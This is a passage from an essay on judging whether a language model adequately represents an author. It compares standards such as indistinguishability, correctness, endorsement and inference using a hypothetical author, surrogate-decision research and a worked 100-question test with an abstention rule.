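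## What would count as adequate representation

We could say a model represents an author adequately if experts can't tell its answers from the author's, if experts judge its answers correct, if the author endorses them, or if they follow from what the author published. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

### Four standards in conflict

Strasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that authors and experts may disagree about what the author would say. They planned to have Dennett, the research team and independent experts rate the same outputs, which would have shown how often the raters disagree, but the published results include no ratings by Dennett.

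Clara Voss's case can show how the standards lead to different judgements. Suppose that at some point after 1998 she decided that small electric cars could stay in city centres, but told only a friend, and that she attacked the mayor in print for years, then came to admire the mayor after a conversation at a dinner. A model of her might give either her earlier or her current view on each subject.

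| Answer | Experts take it for hers | Experts judge it correct | Voss endorses it | It follows from her published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A car with nobody in it is still a car. Send it home." | Yes | No | No | No |
| Driverless taxis would be acceptable on condition of non-occupation of kerb space. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Clear out every private car, however small." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
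| "I would vote for the mayor again." | No | No | Yes | No |

The answer about small cars resembles the answer about robots that misled experts on Dennett, who favored the view in his earlier books over his own reply. A student of his philosophy might reasonably do the same, and care more about what his theory implies than about what he thought on one day in 2022.

But authors don't accept everything that follows from their work. If someone pointed out to Voss that her argument also excludes ambulances parked outside a clinic, she would probably add an exception for them. A model that inferred a ban on ambulances would have reasoned correctly from her essay but got her opinion wrong. And when an author's books contradict each other, they lead to opposite conclusions.

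Endorsement is the right standard for what an author thinks now, but it is hard to measure. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, describe an ideal test in which people judge whether they could plausibly have said what the model wrote and would endorse it. They consider this test unreliable because some people are stricter than others about what sounds like them, and it can't be used for people who have died. They add a second test, in which people who know the person try to tell the real messages from the model's.

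This second test is easier to run, but "Send it home" would pass it, so it's better to fix the first. Voss could write down her own answers before she sees the model's, so fluent prose can't sway her. The questions should also call for definite answers, because an author can endorse a vague answer, like the Dennett model's on free will, without agreeing to much.

### Which version of the author?

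Authors change, so Annoni and colleagues ask which version of a person a model is supposed to match. Schwitzgebel, in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, describes a replica as a snapshot or an average of a person's output over time. An average can represent the person worse than any snapshot. If Voss wanted a total ban on cars in one decade and no ban in another, a model that recommended a weekend ban would attribute to her a compromise she never held.

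Taking the latest view doesn't always work either. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, imagines Alice, whose church teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin. She has defended this teaching for years but has recently begun to doubt it. She has confided in a friend, while repeating the old view to her family because she fears their judgement. A model that picks the view she has expressed most often will give the old one, and a model that picks the most recent can't choose, because she expressed both in the same period. Someone who reads the messages can see whom she was talking to and take that into account.

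Which version of an author a model should represent depends on what the reader wants to know. A student writing about "True Believers" wants the views Dennett held when he wrote that essay, while a journalist writing about chatbots in 2023 would have wanted his opinion that year. One model could serve both readers if it gave the date of the views in each answer.

### Fidelity and novelty

Bhavya Sharma, who built the replica of Schwitzgebel, argues that such systems trade fidelity to the original corpus against novelty. A replica with perfect fidelity could only quote, and Dennett himself discussed using his model that way. Most users want more, such as a synthesis of the author's ideas or an answer to a new question. But with too much novelty, the answers become random or generic, and the author's distinctive views disappear.

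Schwitzgebel reports Sharma's comparison with a program that recommends restaurants. A good one suggests new places that resemble your favourites. It would be no use if it named only places you already go to or picked at random. You could adjust how adventurous it is. If you mostly eat Mexican and Indian food, a cautious setting would find you more of the same, while a bolder one might suggest a new Thai restaurant that people with similar tastes rate highly.

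The drawback of novelty is that an author model relies more on other people's writing as it moves away from the author's own, just as the program recommends the Thai restaurant partly on the evidence of other diners. You can try the restaurant and decide whether you like it, but only Voss can decide whether she agrees with a new opinion attributed to her. The ordinary temperature setting doesn't control this kind of novelty, since it works independently of her reasons.

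If fidelity means matching what the author endorses, it conflicts less with novelty. "Let driverless taxis in if they never park" is new but faithful to Voss, while an exact quotation from 1998 about small cars is unfaithful because Voss no longer endorses it. New answers are riskier because there is less evidence that the author endorses them, but a builder can measure the added risk.

Schwitzgebel also suggests that a replica might evolve, as a person does, if its speculations helped shape its later outputs. But the replica could then use a mistaken answer about taxis as evidence for an answer about buses. It might develop interesting opinions, but after a few years there would be little reason to attribute them to Voss.

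### The digital-twin metaphor

Engineers call a computer model a "digital twin" when a continuous stream of data keeps it matched to a physical object. Annoni and colleagues explain that a car's dashboard display counts because sensors keep updating it, while a three-dimensional model that never changes does not, however precise it is. Engineers can also check a turbine's twin by measuring the turbine.

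An author model trained on a fixed set of books is more like the unchanging three-dimensional model. A builder can add each new essay to a searchable library, but an essay every few months is a poor substitute for sensor readings, and no instrument measures what Voss believes in between.

Annoni and colleagues consider three meanings of "twin" when applied to a person. The least demanding requires the model to produce outputs similar to the person's. A stricter one requires access to the information that shaped the person and the ability to act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. The strictest also requires similar conscious experience. They argue that current systems fail all three.

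The evidence on outputs is the weakest part of their case. They cite the Dennett quiz as showing that experts could reliably tell the model's answers from Dennett's, but the experts were wrong about half the time, and a newer model might pass the same test. Even passing wouldn't show that a model speaks for the author, since the author might still reject its answers.

The stricter reading requires things that many author models don't need. Annoni and colleagues object that a model trained only on Derek Parfit's philosophy would lack his passion for photography. This matters if the model is presented as Parfit, but much less if it only answers questions about personal identity. Their demand that a model give the right answer for the right reason is more useful. A model might predict that Parfit liked photography because many people of his background did, when the right reason might be his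 trips to photograph Venice. Such a model would probably be wrong about what he liked to photograph.

A model's label may affect how much people trust it. Annoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read about crime as a "virus" favoured social reform, while those who read about it as a "predator" favoured tougher enforcement. They call for similar research on labels for personalised models. For now they suggest "role-playing system", which compares the model to an actor, or the more technical "linguistic pattern engine". *From AI SIM to AI twinning* places such systems on a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. None of these labels indicates how often the answers are right, so readers also need a test result.

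### Replicas as tools for particular contexts

In *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025), researchers who met in Singapore in September 2025 propose judging replicas by their use. They argue that "digital duplicates" are tools for particular contexts and should not be treated as general-purpose technology. Schwitzgebel and Sharma are among the co-authors. The journal version, *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), appeared in July 2026.

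The framework has two tiers and is based on harm and proportionality. Four values support it: permission to use the person's information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The importance of each value can vary between medicine, education, memorials and entertainment.

What an author model has to get right depends on how it is used. A remark invented for Voss in a museum game does little harm if visitors know it is a game. The same remark in evidence to a planning inquiry could affect what the city builds. A general claim that the model is "90% faithful" would do little to help decide whether to use it in either place.

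### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

When an adult patient can't be asked what they want, because they are unconscious or have severe dementia, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. In many countries the surrogate has to follow the principle of substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this principle into the question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if able to, and the moral claim that acting on the answer is the ethical choice. The moral claim is harder to justify for authors, because knowing what Voss would say about taxis doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to publish it for her.

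Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review of 16 studies, compared 19,526 predictions with patients' own answers about hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those whom patients had chosen were no more accurate, and neither were those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies with a median agreement of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%. One of those studies found that earlier discussion helped.

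We can't safely conclude that an author model with 70% accuracy predicts its author as well as a husband predicts his wife, because accuracy depends on how common each answer is. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their surrogates predicted the answers. The surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time.

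*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a simple rule on scenarios about life-saving treatment. The rule predicted that patients would want treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It used no other information about them. It was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates.

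Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed fine-tuning a language model on material such as a patient's emails, blog posts and medical records, then using it to predict what the patient would choose. This is very close to an author model, except that most patients have written less and few have published their views on treatments such as ventilation.

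The proposal attracted more than a dozen published responses. Critics object that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, that people present an edited version of themselves on social media, and that a model may default to majority opinion from its original training. Some argue that a model would have to be much more accurate than relatives to justify its costs. Others fear that relatives who disagree with the model would feel obliged to prove it wrong. Critics also object that predicting a patient's choice, however accurately, isn't the same as the patient making it.

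Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that relatives' predictions are also inaccurate and sensitive to wording, and that some patients have no relatives to ask. They would use the predictor only as advice. They accept that experiments must determine its accuracy, and report that a related prototype using other machine-learning methods was up to 70.6% accurate. Two of the prototype's developers had criticised the original proposal.

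They also hope for something like the 85% that interview-based agents achieved in a study by Park and colleagues, which they say would be much better than most relatives would do. But the 85% is normalised by people's own consistency and the 68% for relatives isn't, so the real gap may be small or absent.

Marchegiani raises a more basic problem. If the patient's messages state a relevant preference, the predictor is unnecessary because doctors should read the messages themselves. The messages also show when they were sent, to whom, and whether the patient was joking. If the messages contain nothing relevant, the predictor is unhelpful and possibly misleading, because it will still produce an answer based on what other people tend to want, probably in the patient's style.

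Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a "Patient Preference Retriever", which searches the patient's writings and displays exact quotations for and against a treatment, each with its date, context and a link to the source. This exposes more private material than a predictor would. That matters less for an author's published books, but it could matter a great deal for letters and diaries.

The argument applies well to authors, but it leaves too little room for inference. If a reader asks about driverless taxis, a retriever could find page 31 of Voss's essay, but the reader would still have to work out what the passage implies about them. A model can help with this if it shows the passage and presents its conclusion as an inference.

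Patients and authors also differ in whether someone has to answer for them. The hospital has to decide whether to treat the patient, so a prediction of the patient's wishes that is right 70% of the time may be better than none. But hardly anyone has to attribute an opinion about taxis to Voss. A newspaper can print that she has never discussed them, and an author model can usually decline to answer.

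### A test with 100 questions

Suppose Voss agrees to test a model of herself. An outsider writes 100 questions that neither she nor the builders have seen. She answers them, then reads the model's answers and accepts 90 of them. If the questions are a fair sample of what readers ask, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy is about 83% to 94%.

Eight of the ten errors are on the 30 questions her published work doesn't address, and the other two are on the 70 it does. If errors fell at random, eight or more of the ten would be on those 30 questions less than once in a thousand tests.

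| Questions | Accepted | Rejected | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her work addresses | 68 | 2 | 97% | 90% to 99% |
| Her work does not address | 22 | 8 | 73% | 56% to 86% |
| All | 90 | 10 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

The overall accuracy of 90% depends on this mix of questions. If 70 of every 100 questions were on subjects she hadn't addressed, the same model's accuracy would be about 80% (0.3 × 97% + 0.7 × 73%). Readers are likely to ask about new subjects, because they can look up the old ones, so a builder should report accuracy for the two groups separately.

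The figures also show when the model should decline to answer. Let a wrong answer do c times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the model answers a group of questions and gets R right and W wrong, the net benefit is:

R − cW

Answering is therefore worthwhile when c is less than R/W. For subjects her work addresses, this limit is 68/2, or 34. For other subjects, it is 22/8, or 2.75.

Suppose a wrong answer is five times as harmful as a right one is useful. If the model answers everything, the net benefit is 90 − 50 = 40. If it answers only the 70 questions her work addresses, the net benefit is 68 − 10 = 58, because it gives up 22 right answers to avoid eight wrong ones. Someone who looked only at the overall accuracy would have the model answer everything, since 90 right answers outweigh 10 wrong ones unless a wrong answer is at least nine times as harmful as a right one is useful.

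In practice, software has to decide which questions her work addresses, and it will make mistakes. Suppose it answers six of the 30 questions it should decline and declines seven of the 70 it should answer, so that it answers 69 in total. If the model's errors are spread evenly within each group, about 3.4 of those answers will be wrong, giving an accuracy of 95%, which is still clearly better than 90%.

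A better rule would also separate subjects her reasons apply to from subjects where nothing she wrote helps. Perhaps 15 of the 30 unaddressed questions are like the one about taxis, and the model gets 14 right, while the other 15 are like the one about the mayor, and it gets eight right. The model should then try to answer the first kind in many settings where it should decline the second. A builder would need more questions to establish this, because groups of 15 are too small.

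Voss should also mark answers from the same model without access to her essays. If she again accepts 22 of 30 answers on subjects the essays don't address, the test has detected no benefit from the essays on those subjects. The model may still be right about her, but only in the way it would be right about many other people.

### What the answer should disclose

In both errors on subjects her work addresses, the model might have stated opinions she has since given up, such as the one about small cars. If she has given that one up, "Voss thinks small cars should go" is false, but "Voss argued in 1998 that small cars should go" is still true. The date doesn't reveal her current opinion, but it keeps the output from implying that she still holds the old one. It has to be the date of the passage, because updating the library doesn't show what she thinks now.

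If the model has to cite a passage for every claim about Voss, it has reason to decline when it can't find one, and to mark its answer as an inference when the passage supplies only a premise. Directly supported claims, inferences and refusals each need different wording.

| What the corpus contains | What the model should write |
|---|---|
| A direct statement | Voss argued in 1998 that parked cars take up space where people could sit and talk (page 31). |
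| A reason that bears on the question | Voss has published nothing on driverless taxis. Her objection to parked cars (1998, page 31) suggests that she would admit them if they never park. |
| Conflicting statements | Voss opposed a tram line in 1996 and supported one in 2004. Both passages follow. |
| Nothing relevant | Voss has published nothing that indicates what she thinks of this. |

The tram example is also invented, but it shows why a model shouldn't silently choose between passages, since a reader who sees both can ask what changed.

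Strasser and colleagues recommended making clear that even the best model is only a model and will sometimes differ greatly from the author. That warning applies to every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which to doubt. A label on an inference could also include the fact that Voss accepted 22 of 30 answers on subjects she hadn't addressed. The builders should repeat the test when they change the model, because the old figures may no longer apply.

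### Study aids, public statements and binding decisions

A careful student who gets a wrong answer from a study aid may lose only the few minutes it takes to open the book. If c is 1 or 2, the model can attempt all 100 questions, with its inferences labelled. Strasser and colleagues thought the better outputs of their pilot nearly matched what first-year students might write about Dennett, which is good enough for suggesting where to look. But they also worried that students would use the model instead of reading the author's work. For students who do, mistakes last longer and do more harm, so the model should decline to answer more often.

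A public statement should meet a higher standard because people will repeat it, and Voss may have to spend weeks correcting a mistake. If c is 10, the measured accuracy suggests that the model could still answer questions on subjects her work addresses, since the limit there was 34. But that limit depends on just two errors, and at the lower end of the interval, 90%, it falls to about 9, so the model should decline even these questions. Voss should therefore read each statement before anyone publishes it under her name, and no accuracy score would replace her authorisation. At 97% accuracy, she could expect to reject about two in every 70 statements.

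Suppose Voss has had a stroke and can't communicate, and her publisher must decide whether to allow a shortened edition of her essays for schools. As in a hospital, someone has to decide for her. The model should give the person with legal authority the dated passages for and against the edition, in her own words, and leave the decision to them. If it adds a prediction, it should keep that separate from the evidence. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made medical decisions for others supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made.

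The person deciding also needs to know whether the model predicts what Voss would choose or what best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favour values for medical decisions, so they wouldn't withhold intravenous drugs just because a fear of needles would have made the patient refuse. For an author, this approach could easily turn into correcting her. If Voss hated all shortened editions for no reason she could defend, the model should still report that, even if such editions seem consistent with her belief in public education.

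### Testing a model of a dead author

If Voss died in 2010, nobody could run the test with 100 questions, so we couldn't measure how many of the model's new answers she would accept. We could still check whether the model quotes her accurately, dates its passages correctly, draws inferences that her reasons support and gives the same answer when someone rewords the question.

Builders could fine-tune a model on what an author wrote before 2005 and ask it about subjects she took up later. This would also test whether it could predict changes in her views. However, the base model's training data may already include her later essays, so leaving them out of the fine-tuning wouldn't hide them. The test would also cover only subjects she chose to write about, which may be the ones on which her views were clearest. The model could do worse on subjects she avoided.

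Earp and colleagues face a similar problem with unconscious patients. They propose testing predictors on people who can still answer questions about hypothetical illnesses, and comparing the results with relatives' predictions. Builders could test their method on living essayists who have published about as much as Voss did. If 20 of them accepted 73% of the answers the method produced for them on new subjects, we would have a reasonable estimate of its accuracy. Voss might have been easier or harder to predict than they were, so the label on her model should state that the figure comes from other authors.

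An author's unpublished letters would be a more direct test. No model could have trained on them, and they might contain opinions she never intended to print. Experts could write questions from the letters and compare the model's answers with hers before anyone added the letters to its library. They would still have to judge whether she was candid with the recipient.
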